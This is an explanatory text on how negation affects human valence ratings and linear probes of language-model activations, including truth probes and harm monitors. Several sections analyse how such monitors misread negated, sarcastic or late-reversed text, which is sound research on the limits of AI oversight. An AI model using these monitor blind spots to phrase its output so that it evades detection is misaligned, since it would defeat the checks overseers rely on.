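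Adverbs of degree had smaller and less consistent effects. The adverb made no perceptible difference in more than a third of the phrases. "Certainly" strengthened "important" by 0.21 but weakened "hope" by 0.31, perhaps because "certainly hope" can suggest doubt. "Less" was the exception, and lowered the ratings of positive words by 0.835 on average. It behaves like a negator, although word lists usually group it with "fairly" and "very".

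#### Is the effect symmetrical?

In a smaller study in Hebrew, students rated negated adjectives even closer to the middle. In *Negation as positivity in disguise*, Giora, Balaban and colleagues (2004) had 30 students rate pairs of sentences on seven-point scales, such as one from ugly (1) to pretty (7). Negative adjectives like "ugly" averaged 1.23, and negated positive ones like "not pretty" averaged 3.61, just below the midpoint of 4. On the scales where 7 was the positive end, positive adjectives like "fresh" averaged 6.64, and negated negative ones like "not rotten" averaged 4.23.

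The distance from "ugly" to "not pretty" (2.38) is almost the same as the distance from "fresh" to "not rotten" (2.41), which Giora and colleagues take as evidence against Horn's asymmetry. Their method may have exaggerated how close the phrases are to the midpoint, since students who see "ugly" and "not pretty" side by side have a reason to rate them differently. In the larger study, annotators compared each phrase with a mixture of unrelated terms and rated negated praise well into the negative half of the scale. In both studies, negation usually produces less than a full reversal.

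Giora and colleagues also showed 30 students 16 pairs such as "What you said was a lie" and "What you said was not true" and asked which version they would use to be polite. The students chose the negated version for an average of 14.27 of the 16 pairs. People seem to know that "not" keeps some of the positive word's meaning, and they use it to soften bad news.

### What happens to the negated word

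To study how people reach the interpretations that ratings measure, psychologists often use *priming*, the tendency to recognise a word faster after reading something related. In another experiment by Giora and colleagues, 36 students read "This instrument is sharp", "This instrument is not sharp" or "This instrument is blunt". A tenth of a second later they saw a string of letters and had to decide whether it was a word. After "sharp", they took an average of 393 milliseconds to recognise "piercing" and 430 to recognise an unrelated word. The averages after "not sharp" were the same. After "blunt" there was almost no difference between the two words. So at that point "not sharp" acted like "sharp" and unlike "blunt". The effect was statistically reliable across participants but not across sentences, so it may depend partly on the sentences used.

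People's early reactions to a negated phrase can also follow the valence of the word being negated. *Processing negated sentences with contradictory predicates* (Kaup, Lüdtke and Zwaan, 2006) describes a 2002 priming study by Roland Deutsch in which "no war" primed negative words such as "disease" just as "a war" did, while "no party" still primed positive ones. A detector based only on these early reactions would pick up the noun's valence and miss the negation.

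#### The two-step account

Kaup and colleagues argue that readers of a negated sentence first represent the situation it denies and then the actual one. Their participants read sentences like "The door was not open" in German, waited, and then named the object in a picture of an open or closed door. After 750 milliseconds, they named the door about equally fast in both cases (643 milliseconds for closed and 648 for open). After 1,500 milliseconds, they were faster when the door was closed (611 milliseconds, compared with 634 for open), suggesting that they had a closed door in mind by then.

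The evidence for such a specific timetable is weak. The difference is 23 milliseconds, different people took part at each delay, and the key test fell just short of significance across participants (p = 0.057), though it was significant across sentences. The null result at 750 milliseconds doesn't show that readers were picturing an open door. An earlier experiment by the same group gives better evidence for the first step. Participants who had just read that the elephant was not above the giraffe responded faster to a picture of the elephant above the giraffe than to one of the giraffe above the elephant.

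Mayo, Schul and Burnstein (2004), in *"I am not guilty" vs "I am innocent"*, suggest that readers process a negated adjective differently depending on whether it has a ready opposite. Readers can store "not tidy" as "messy", but "romantic" has no such opposite, so they have to store "romantic" with a tag that marks it as false. They can later lose the tag and may then remember the reverse of what they read. In the experiments, people read a description such as "Tom is not a tidy person" and judged whether a behaviour fitted it. When the adjective had a ready opposite, they responded faster to behaviour that matched the intended meaning. When it had none, Mayo and colleagues report that the negated description brought the wrong associations to mind, though Kaup and colleagues regard the results for these adjectives as ambiguous.

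If readers could merge "not" with its target directly, seeing "not" early might help them. In *Can We Prepare to Negate?*, Dudschig and Kaup (2020) showed 20 people the German word for "not" or "now", followed by "left" or "right", and asked them to press the key that the phrase indicated, so the correct response to "not left" was the right-hand key. People took 645 milliseconds on average with "not" and 525 with "now". A longer gap between the two words, up to 1,500 milliseconds, made responses faster overall but didn't significantly reduce the delay from negation. When crosses, ticks and arrows replaced the words, the delay was only 55 milliseconds, and time to prepare didn't reduce it either. Dudschig and Kaup think this fits the two-step account, since people can't imagine the denied direction before knowing what it is.

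#### Objections to the two-step account

Many of these experiments present negations without context. In conversation, people usually deny something that someone might have expected, and readers seem to handle such negations more easily. Mante Nieuwland and Gina Kuperberg found that readers immediately took account of the negation in sentences like "With the proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous". Nieuwland later found that this happens only when the sentence makes its ending highly predictable. According to *"Looking at" Negation*, some studies find that negative sentences take longer to process even in a supportive context.

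Researchers also dispute the timing. *Do Not Resonate with Actions* used magnetic stimulation while people read about actions, and found an effect of negation 500 to 700 milliseconds after the words appeared. The two-step account predicts no difference between affirmative and negative sentences at that stage. *Mental simulation of the factual and the illusory in negation processing* describes the choice between one-step and two-step accounts as still vigorously debated.

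Researchers also disagree about whether a negated idea stays in mind after reading. In earlier work, Kaup proposed that it fades if the thing is absent from the situation described. Cookies should fade after "Mary bakes bread but no cookies", but photographs should stay in mind after "Elizabeth burns the letters but not the photographs", because the photographs still exist. Giora and colleagues counter with a line from a restaurant bill, "The price does not include 12% service". The service charge is absent from the price, but the line is meant to keep diners thinking about it. In *Negation in Context* (Giora, Fein and colleagues, 2007), readers kept a negated idea in mind if the text signalled that the topic would continue, and dropped it if the topic changed.

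### A linear decoder for the brain

The closest human counterpart to a linear probe is in *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives* (Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues, 2024). In its first experiment, 78 people read phrases such as "really good" and "not good" one word at a time and moved a mouse towards a point on a scale to show what the phrase meant. For affirmative phrases, they moved the mouse towards the adjective's side of the scale and kept it there. For negated phrases, they moved it towards the adjective's side between 450 and 580 milliseconds after the adjective appeared, and towards the opposite side from 700 milliseconds. They placed "not good" nearer the middle than "bad", and their answers varied more for negated phrases.

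In the first version of this experiment, participants received negative feedback if they placed "really not good" in the outer fifth of the scale at either end, which could have taught them to choose the middle. Zuanazzi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 55 new people and no feedback on their interpretations, and found the same pattern.

They then recorded magnetic fields from the brains of 26 people at 157 sensors. At each moment, they trained a logistic regression to distinguish adjectives at the low end of a scale (bad, cool, quiet, dark) from those at the high end (good, warm, loud, bright). This is the same method that produces many linear probes, with sensor readings in place of a model's activations. They trained it on affirmative phrases only and tested it on negated ones, using the adjective as the correct label. The possible outcomes were easy to tell apart:

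- If negation inverts the representation, the decoder should take "not good" for "bad", giving an AUROC below 0.5.
- If negation produces something unrelated to the original scale, the AUROC should be about 0.5.
- If negation weakens the representation or leaves it alone, the AUROC should stay above 0.5.

The decoder scored above 0.5 in four periods between 130 and 550 milliseconds after the adjective appeared, so it still detected "good" in "not good". To test whether negation weakened the signal or had no effect on it, the team trained a second decoder on both negated and non-negated phrases and tested it on each kind separately. This decoder did worse on negated phrases between 130 and 190 milliseconds, which suggests that negation weakened the signal.

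Coopmans, Mai and Martin (2024) point out in their commentary *"Not" in the brain and behavior* that the brain might respond alike to "good" in affirmative and negated phrases because people are seeing the same word. Zuanazzi and colleagues had already considered this possibility, arguing that the adjectives on each side look too different for a linear decoder to rely on their appearance, and that the signal lasts longer than purely visual processing should. Coopmans and colleagues find the difference between affirmative and negated phrases more interesting, but the evidence for it comes from a window of 60 milliseconds.

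The recordings also can't rule out a later reversal. When the team pooled all the phrases, they could no longer tell low adjectives from high ones after 560 milliseconds, but participants didn't start moving the mouse towards the opposite side until 700 milliseconds. The decoder may therefore have lost its signal before any change of sign. Someone using a linear probe on a language model would make the equivalent mistake if they read the activation at the adjective and assumed that it held the model's final interpretation.

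### Where a correct read-out should land

These ratings make some apparent failures look less serious. Suppose a valence read-out reproduced the Hebrew ratings with only random errors, which had a spread of one point on the seven-point scale. "Fresh" and "ugly" are 5.41 points apart, so the AUROC formula given earlier gives more than 0.99 for plain adjectives. "Not rotten" and "not pretty" are only 0.62 points apart, which gives about 0.67. An evaluator who labelled one phrase positive and the other negative would conclude that the read-out had trouble with negation, even though it matched human ratings about as closely as it did for the plain words. A fairer test would compare its scores with human ratings of the same phrases. An AUROC well below 0.5 would still be a bad sign, because the read-out would tend to reverse the order in which people rate the phrases.

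A score near the middle is also hard to interpret, because the speaker may have denied that something was good, given a lukewarm verdict, or hedged a favourable one.

A middle score is correct for a negated adjective only when something can lie between the adjective and its opposite. This is true of all the adjectives in the brain study, as it is of "good" and "bad". Nothing lies between "dead" and "alive", so "The patient is not alive" should score as low as "The patient is dead".

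## What a linear read-out can and cannot compute

In the film-review example with two-number activations, we assumed that the model had computed and stored the speaker's real approval. A model might instead store only the word's valence and whether the sentence contains a negation. In that case, no weighted sum can give the right sign for all of "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad".

### Why a weighted sum can't reverse a sign

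Let $s$ be the valence of the word, +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", and let $n$ be the polarity of the sentence, +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated. If "not" simply reverses the sign, the composed value is the product $s \cdot n$. A linear read-out computes $as + bn + c$ for some weights $a$ and $b$ and constant $c$. To match the sign of the product for every combination of $s$ and $n$, it has to satisfy four inequalities.

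| Phrase | $s$ | $n$ | $s \cdot n$ | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | +1 | +1 | +1 | $a + b + c > 0$ |
| not bad | −1 | −1 | +1 | $-a - b + c > 0$ |
| bad | −1 | +1 | −1 | $-a + b + c < 0$ |
| not good | +1 | −1 | −1 | $a - b + c < 0$ |

Adding the inequalities for "good" and "not bad" gives $2c > 0$, while adding those for "bad" and "not good" gives $2c < 0$. No value of $c$ satisfies both, so no choice of weights works.

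"Not" can only add a fixed amount to a weighted sum. Changing $n$ from +1 to −1 moves the score by $-2b$, whatever the word. But in people's ratings, "not" lowers the scores of positive words and raises those of negative ones.

A longer activation doesn't help by itself. If each of its 4,096 numbers is a weighted sum of $s$, $n$ and a constant, then any weighted sum of those numbers still has the form $as + bn + c$, and the same proof applies.

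A linear read-out can classify at most three of the four phrases correctly. With $a = b = 1$ and $c = -1$, for example, only "good" scores above zero, so the read-out misclassifies "not bad". Its AUROC is still exactly 0.5, as it is for every choice of weights. "Good" outscores "not good" only if $b$ is positive, but "not bad" outscores "bad" only if $b$ is negative. The other two comparisons likewise require opposite signs of $a$, so two of the four comparisons fail for any nonzero $a$ and $b$.

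The verdict is negative when exactly one of two things is present, an unfavourable word or a negation. Logicians call this pattern *exclusive or*, or XOR. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, mixed two such signs at random into vectors of 64 numbers and trained probes to detect whether the signs were equal. A linear probe was right 50.1% of the time, and a probe that could also multiply pairs of numbers was always right. The linear probe could have reached 75% by getting three of the four cases right, but the four cases pull its weights equally hard in opposite directions and leave them near zero.

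### When the model does the multiplication

The proof limits the read-out and not the model, whose layers also contain non-linear steps. A common one, called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. Two of them are enough to multiply the signs:

$$s \cdot n = \text{ReLU}(s + n) + \text{ReLU}(-s - n) - 1$$

When $s$ and $n$ agree, one of the ReLU terms is 2 and the total is 1. When they disagree, both terms are 0 and the total is −1. If a layer writes this result along a new direction, the activation holds $(s, n, s \cdot n)$, and a read-out with weights (0, 0, 1) classifies all four phrases correctly. So if a linear probe succeeds on a balanced set of all four, that is good evidence that the model combined the word with the negation before the point where the probe reads the activation.

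A model that handles negation in one construction may not handle it in another. Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025), in *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained small networks to find values for up to five true-or-false variables that would make a logical formula true. Every architecture solved at least 87% of the standard test formulas, though randomly guessing a value for every variable would succeed about half the time on average. They then left certain combinations out of training, such as "not" applied to an "or". Plain Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, failed on even the simplest formulas with the missing combination. These Transformers seem to have learned a separate negation for each operator. The networks had fewer than two million parameters and were never trained on ordinary language. Large language models are trained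 on text where "not" precedes almost everything, so they seem more likely to make errors with rarer devices such as "failed to".

Even a product that the model has stored may be hard to read with a linear probe. Models appear to hold more concepts than an activation has numbers, so the directions must overlap. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that if 100 of a million concepts are active at once, a non-linear method could recover them from about 920 numbers, but a linear one would need about 20,000. A typical activation has 4,096. This estimate is for recovering every concept, but a monitor needs only one, which the model may store with less overlap than the rest. The paper also shows that a linear probe can be perfect on familiar combinations of concepts and then fail on new ones.

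### What affirmative training data leave open

On the plain film reviews, a probe that tracked the words would fit the labels as well as one that tracked the meaning. The same is true of any training set with only affirmative sentences, because $n$ is always +1 and $s \cdot n$ equals $s$ in every example.

Accuracy on ordinary test data may not show which of the two a probe has learned. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 test sentences contain a negation. A probe that reads only $s$ gets the 950 affirmative sentences right and all 50 negated ones wrong, so its accuracy is 95%. If it instead guessed at random on the negated sentences, its expected accuracy would be 97.5%.

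Which feature the probe picks up depends on how strongly the activations vary along each direction. Let the activation be $(ks, n, s \cdot n)$, so that the valence of the word is stored $k$ times as strongly as the product. In affirmative training data, the average favourable activation is $(k, 1, 1)$ and the average unfavourable one is $(-k, 1, -1)$. The difference between them points along $(k, 0, 1)$, and the score of any new sentence is

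$$k^2 s + s \cdot n = s\,(k^2 + n)$$

A negated sentence scores $s(k^2 - 1)$. Every negated sentence therefore gets the sign of its word if $k$ is above 1 and the sign of its meaning if $k$ is below 1. If $k$ is exactly 1, they all score zero.

A sprinkling of negated sentences in the training set helps less than one might hope. If a share $q$ of the training sentences contain a negation, the same method gives the score

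$$(1 - 2q)\,k^2 s + s \cdot n$$

which is right about negated sentences only if $(1 - 2q)k^2$ is below 1. With 5% negated sentences and $k = 1.1$, it is 1.09, so the probe still gets all of them wrong. With $k = 2$, negated sentences would have to make up more than 37.5% of the training set. At 50% the valence term disappears, however strong it was, which is a good argument for training on matched pairs. Logistic regression can manage with fewer, since it keeps adjusting the weights while it misclassifies examples, but a heavy penalty on large weights can stop it early.

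### XORs of unrelated features

*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (Marks, 2024) examines a more general version of this problem. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had suggested that models that represent two features linearly often represent their XOR as well, even without an obvious use for it. Marks thought this was absurd and ran experiments to disprove it.

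The test sentences were true and false statements about cities, such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela", half with "Alice:" in front and half with "Bob:". Marks read the activations at the final full stop, in layer 14 of the open model LLaMA-2-13B. Linear probes could tell almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, an XOR which has no obvious use. After Marks shuffled the model's weights, the probes no longer beat the 75% accuracy that a linear read-out can reach without a stored product. So their success depended on something the model had learned, not merely on having thousands of activation values to draw on.

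The finding may not hold for other models and datasets. One commenter repeated the test on another model, using Amazon reviews instead of the cities. Probes for the name and for the review's valence were each more than 90% accurate, but the XOR probe's accuracy varied by layer and never exceeded 75%. The commenter called this a low-confidence early result.

Marks argued that if models did represent XORs this freely, linear probes should hardly ever work on new kinds of text, yet they often do. Suppose a probe learns feature $a$ from data in which an unrelated feature $b$ is always absent. Throughout that data, $a$ and the XOR of $a$ and $b$ are the same. If the model stores both equally strongly, the probe takes half its score from each, and the halves cancel once $b$ is present. This is the $k = 1$ case above, except that $b$ could be anything that stays constant in the training set, such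 as whether the text is about films. Marks's probe for truth, trained on Alice's statements, worked on Bob's, although it did less well when moved from affirmative statements to negated ones.

The most likely reason is that plain features are stored more strongly. In Marks's data, the negation and the name lay along the first and third strongest directions of variation, while their XOR appeared only from the sixth onwards. Shah thought this was natural because plain features help a model more in predicting text, so the model devotes more of its capacity to them.

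*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) offers a different explanation, based on a toy network trained to detect every pair of active inputs among 100. The network's neurons responded to so many mixtures of inputs that a weighted sum of them could recover any logical function of a pair, including XOR. But the weights for XOR added up to twice as much as the weights for a single input. Probe training usually penalizes large weights, so a probe that could fit its training data either way would tend to use the single input.

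A commenter on Marks's post proved that the XORs of every combination of $N$ features can all be linearly readable only if the activation has roughly $2^{N/2}$ dimensions or more. LLaMA-2-13B's activations have 5,120 dimensions, which is enough for at most 24 features.

A preference for plain features usually helps, because it keeps irrelevant changes of topic from throwing a probe off. With negation it works against the monitor, because the composed value is an XOR and the preference pulls the probe back towards the words. Shah's replies suggest this problem may be avoidable, since a model might need an XOR with "not" to register the effect of "not". A model that relies on the composed value to predict what comes next could store it as strongly as any plain feature. The mathematics does not determine whether $k$ is above or below 1 for valence or truth in a real model.

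### Negation as a scaled inversion

Values of exactly +1 and −1 ignore the ratings that put "not good" well short of "bad". Hermann, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2013), in *"Not not bad" is not "bad"*, built that shortfall into their account of negation. They split a word's vector into a *domain*, which records the kind of thing the word is about, and a *value* within that domain. Negation leaves the domain alone, so "not blue" is still about colour, and multiplies the value by $-\mu$, where $\mu$ is between 0 and 1. They didn't fix $\mu$. With a factor of 0.6, and "bad" at −1, the results are:

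| Phrase | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| bad | | −1 |
| not bad | −0.6 × −1 | 0.6 |
| not not bad | −0.6 × 0.6 | −0.36 |

"Not bad" comes out weaker than "good" at +1, and the double negation drifts towards the middle instead of returning to −1.

Multiplying by −0.6 is itself a linear operation, which may seem to contradict the proof. The non-linear part is deciding when to do it, since the value has to be multiplied by 1 in an affirmative sentence and by −0.6 in a negated one. Written out with $s$ and $n$, the composed value is

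$$0.2\,s + 0.8\,(s \cdot n)$$

A read-out that matched this account would therefore give a fifth of its weight to the word and the rest to the product. The negated word should have some influence on the result, and that influence is an error only when it is too large.

A single factor does not fit the human ratings, however. The average shifts in Kiritchenko and Mohammad's data imply a factor of about 0.7 for "good" but only about 0.3 for an equally strong negative word. Hermann and colleagues had no ratings to fit, because they proposed a principle and left experiments for later.

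Hermann and colleagues showed that an existing type of language system couldn't follow the principle, at least with its non-linear step removed. In that system, each word has a vector for its content and a matrix for its effect on neighbouring words, and the matrix of a phrase is the sum of the matrices of its words. "Not" needs a matrix that inverts "good". But "not good" should combine with "film" in the same way that "good" does, because a film that is not good is still a film. The matrix of "not" would therefore have to be zero, and a zero matrix can't invert "good". They solved this by giving each word a number for how far its effect spreads, with zero for "not".

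### Reversals that arrive late

All of this assumes that the read-out is applied to a token where the model has already processed the negation. In "The service was wonderful, said no one ever", as in the sarcastic film review, the reversal comes too late to affect the activation at the favourable word. How a monitor combines its token scores can then determine its output.

The scores below are invented, and positive numbers indicate favourable text. The comparison sentence is "The service was wonderful, said every single guest". Both sentences have the same scores up to and including "said", because the model has processed the same text up to that point.

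| Token or summary | "... said no one ever" | "... said every single guest" |
|---|---|---|
| The, service, was | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| wonderful | 6 | 6 |
| said | 4 | 4 |
| no / every | 1 | 4 |
| one / single | −1 | 3 |
| ever / guest | −4 | 5 |
| **Maximum** | 6 | 6 |
| **Mean** | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| **Last token** | −4 | 5 |

Only the last token's score has the right sign. The maximum doesn't distinguish the sentences. More text can raise a maximum but never lower it, so a harm monitor that uses the maximum still gives a false alarm when a late reversal makes a text harmless. It can catch a late reversal that makes a text harmful, provided the score rises at the end. The mean moves in the right direction but stays above zero, and a longer run of praise before the punchline would dilute the correction further.

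Reading only the last token can make the result too sensitive to how a text ends. Researchers have studied this in *text embeddings*, vectors that stand for a whole passage in search and comparison. Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, compared sentences that begin alike and end differently, such as "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" and "She loves summer for the warm evenings". Averaging over all the tokens made such sentences look too similar. The last token did well on this test, but its accuracy dropped when the researchers added one random token to the end of each sentence. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) also reports that last-token embeddings do worse relative to averages as texts get longer. In the restaurant example, a closing remark about the parking could be enough to erase the −4.

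Springer and colleagues gave the model the text twice and read only the second copy, where even the opening words can draw on the whole of the first. Averages over the first half of the second copy could then usually distinguish sentences that differed only in their endings. A monitor could do the same, but the model would have to process the repeated text just for the monitor, which loses some of the computation saved by reusing activations. Repeating the text also wouldn't help a monitor that must decide whether to interrupt before the sentence is finished.

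### Two opinions and one number

Reported speech can express more than one person's view, a difficulty that no choice of token removes. Polanyi and Zaenen kept a separate total for each person for this reason. Suppose a model stores the speaker's valence and Anna's as separate numbers, (−2, +2) for "Anna loved the film but I hated it" and (+2, −2) for "Anna hated the film but I loved it". A general valence read-out that adds the two numbers gives 0 for both sentences. A read-out with weights (1, 0) gives only the speaker's view, so monitoring both views requires two read-outs and a model that has assigned each value to the right person.

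Some models seem to attach words to grammatical roles in this way. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) analyses activations as sums of *fillers*, such as particular nouns, each multiplied by a vector for its *role*, such as subject or object. Separate linear probes identified the subject, verb and object of simple sentences with high accuracy. If models bind opinions to their holders in the same way, a probe for the speaker's own valence could be linear too. But knowing that Anna is the subject of "said" isn't enough to determine whether the speaker agrees with her.

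## Probing studies of affirmative and negated sentences

A probe trained on affirmative sentences gets negated ones right only if the model stores the composed value more strongly than the wording, so that the ratio $k$ is below 1. Several studies have in effect measured this ratio by fitting a direction to affirmative sentences and applying it to negated ones. In some models the ratio falls from layer to layer, so a probe in a lower layer ranks negated sentences almost exactly backwards, while one trained the same way a few layers higher ranks them correctly.

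### Sentiment in GPT-2 small

Tigges and colleagues ran an early test on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. They found a sentiment direction from short film reviews with a fixed template ("I thought this movie was ..."), completed with favourable or unfavourable words. Besides the difference of averages and logistic regression, they used three other methods:

- *Principal component analysis* (PCA) takes the direction along which the activations vary most.
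- *K-means* sorts the activations into two clusters without using labels, and takes the line between their centres.
- *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) looks for the direction that most changes the model's prediction when its value is swapped between a favourable and an unfavourable review.

The five directions were similar. Their *cosine similarity* (1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones) ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. Their similarity to a random direction was at most about 0.02.

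The team then took 27 examples of negated words, such as "fail" in "You never fail", and compared each word's position along the direction at layer 1 with its position at layer 10.

| Method | Words that changed sides | Median size of the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 100% | 86% |
| DAS | 96% | 107% |
| K-means | 96% | 69% |
| Difference of averages | 89% | 45% |
| PCA | 78% | 44% |

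A size of 100% appears to mean that the word ended up on the opposite side of the average activation, as far from it as it began. By that measure, DAS gives a full reversal, while PCA and the difference of averages give less than half a reversal. Because the result depends so much on the method, the test can't show whether GPT-2 small matches human ratings, in which negation usually produces less than a full reversal.

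The sample has only 27 examples, so each one changes the result by almost four percentage points, and even 27 flips out of 27 are compatible with a true rate of about 90%. The figures also compare a word with itself at an earlier layer, not with the same word in an affirmative sentence. If words like "fail" and "doubt" drifted towards the positive side in every context, some of that drift would count as an effect of negation. Still, the change of sign appeared with all five methods, which suggests that even a small model from 2019 does more than store the valence of each word.

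Tigges and colleagues also found that models collect information about sentiment at punctuation marks. They erased the sentiment direction in Pythia-2.8B, another open model, on reviews it had classified correctly. Accuracy fell by 38% when they erased the direction at every token and by 18% when they erased it only at commas. This is one reason to read the model's activations at a sentence's closing full stop, as most of the studies of truth do.

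### Truth probes and the word "not"

Truth is in one way a cleaner test of negation than valence, because it has no middle value like that of a middling film. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false because the affirmative version is true, so the output of a correct read-out should reverse completely between the two sentences.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's truth probe, a small neural network rather than a linear probe. They trained it on activations from LLaMA 30B, an early Meta model with 60 layers, using statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions. Very few of the statements contained a negation. They then tested it on scientific statements and on similar statements with "not" added, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so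 guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

| Layer | Affirmative facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after training on some negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81% | 37% | 60% |
| 56 | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| 60 | 83% | 41% | 53% |

Results for negated statements about companies were slightly better, at 43% to 56%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probe had learned something that correlates with truth in the training data but not in general.

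Negation had some effect on the probe's output, but too little to raise its accuracy to chance. If "not" had had no effect, each answer that was correct for a sentence would have been wrong for its negation, and accuracy on negated facts would have been about 18%. The actual scores lie between 18% and chance.

Adding negations to the training data helped less than one might expect, but the 550 negated statements about companies made up only about 3% of the new training set. The set also contained the affirmative versions of the test facts, with the opposite labels, so a probe that had learned to score "The earth orbits the sun" as true would tend to score "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as true too.

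#### Close association

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) suggested that such a probe might pick up how closely the terms in a statement are associated, rather than whether the statement is true. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated whether or not there is a "not" between them. A close association means that an affirmative statement about cities is true but that a negated one is false.

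"The Geometry of Truth" (Marks and Tegmark) plots the activations of LLaMA-2-13B for statements such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" and their negations. In the early layers, the direction from false to true statements for affirmative sentences was opposite to the direction for negated ones. The two directions were at right angles in deeper layers, and later they lined up. This pattern would be expected if the model first represented the association between city and country, and later represented truth more prominently.

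Another possibility is that a probe trained to detect truth tracks how likely the text is. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns France the highest probability of any country. The correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones. For translations of Spanish words, the correlations were 0.95 and −0.89. Association and likelihood are hard to tell apart here, since a model trained to predict text will give a high probability to words that usually occur together. Tracking either one would cause a truth probe to make errors on negated sentences.

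### The general and the polarity-dependent direction

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this into a formula. Let $\tau$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate the activation at the final full stop as

$$a = \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation for statements of the same topic and polarity. The *general truth direction* $t_G$ points from false to true in every statement. The *polarity-dependent direction* $t_P$ points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

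| Statement | $\tau$ | $p$ | $\tau p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The last column is +1 whenever the city is in the country named, so it gives the truth of the sentence with the "not" removed. Therefore $t_P$ corresponds to the word's valence in "good" and "not good", and $t_G$ corresponds to the composed value.

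For affirmative statements, $p$ is 1 and the two terms merge into $\tau(t_G + t_P)$. For negated ones they become $\tau(t_G - t_P)$. Apart from a scaling factor, the direction that separates true from false in each kind of statement is therefore

$$t_A = t_G + t_P \qquad\qquad t_N = t_G - t_P$$

Adding the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements gives the general direction, and subtracting them gives the polarity-dependent one. A researcher with only affirmative statements can find the affirmative direction, $t_A$, but cannot split it into these two components.

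What happens when someone applies $t_A$ to negated statements follows from multiplying the two:

$$t_A \cdot t_N = \lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2$$

When $k$, the ratio of $t_P$'s length to $t_G$'s, is above 1, the result is negative and the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. The right angle that Marks and Tegmark saw partway up through the layers of LLaMA-2-13B occurs when $k$ equals 1, where the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones.

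Bürger and colleagues estimated the directions at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, using affirmative and negated versions of statements on six topics. They held out one topic at a time for testing. Classifying by $t_G$ gave high accuracy on both kinds of statement. Classifying by $t_P$ also gave high accuracy on affirmative statements, but its accuracy on negated ones was close to zero. The affirmative direction $t_A$, a mixture of the two, didn't separate true negated statements from false ones, as the formula predicts when the two parts are about equally strong.

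The same two-part structure appeared in Gemma-7B and LLaMA2-13B. True and false versions of comparisons such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two" separated only along $t_G$, as if they were neither affirmative nor negated.

### Measurements from 2026

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, ran the cleanest version of this test, on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. Each fact appeared in four forms (affirmative and true, affirmative and false, negated and true, negated and false), and the facts used for testing were never the ones used for training. With bars for averages, the directions are

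$$t_A = \overline{AT} - \overline{AF} \qquad\qquad t_N = \overline{NT} - \overline{NF}$$

and their sum and difference again give the general and the polarity-dependent direction. At layer 14 of 28, the results were:

| Direction | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, $t_A$ | Affirmative facts | 0.981 |
| Affirmative, $t_A$ | Negated facts | 0.079 |
| General, $t_G$ | Negated facts | 0.954 |

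An AUROC of 0.079 means the ranking is almost completely inverted. All three rows use the same model and layer, so the increase from 0.079 to 0.954 comes entirely from including negated facts when finding the direction.

Vicidomini also reports a cosine similarity of −0.415 between $t_A$ and $t_N$. If the two are about equally long, $k$ is roughly 1.6, so at this layer the model stores the wording about one and a half times as strongly as the truth of the whole sentence. Another result supports this. Vicidomini mixed affirmative and negated pairs and looked for the strongest direction in the differences between their true and false members, without using polarity labels. That direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with $t_P$ and only 0.157 with $t_G$.

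In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a logistic-regression probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, using affirmative statements about cities. From layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, which means they almost always ranked false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. By the middle layers, the probes handled negated statements well.

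They also measured the share of the truth-related variation in the activations that lies along each direction. The square root of the ratio of these shares is a rough estimate of $k$.

| Layer | Share along $t_G$ | Share along $t_P$ | Implied $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 | about 2 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | about 1 |
| 16 | larger than $t_P$'s | shrinking | below 1 |

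The estimates fit the probe's behaviour well, considering that the formula is for a different kind of probe. Poulis and colleagues point out that Bürger and colleagues took their measurements at layer 12 (in the slightly older LLaMA3-8B). Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-part structure is a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of how models represent truth.

That seems right, but their conclusion that probes in the early layers mainly capture sentence polarity does not. A probe that captured only polarity would give all negated statements about the same score, so its AUROC on them would be about 0.5. To get close to 0, a probe has to score false negated statements above true ones almost every time. A probe that tracked whether the city and the country belong together would do this.

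### Layer, model size and training data

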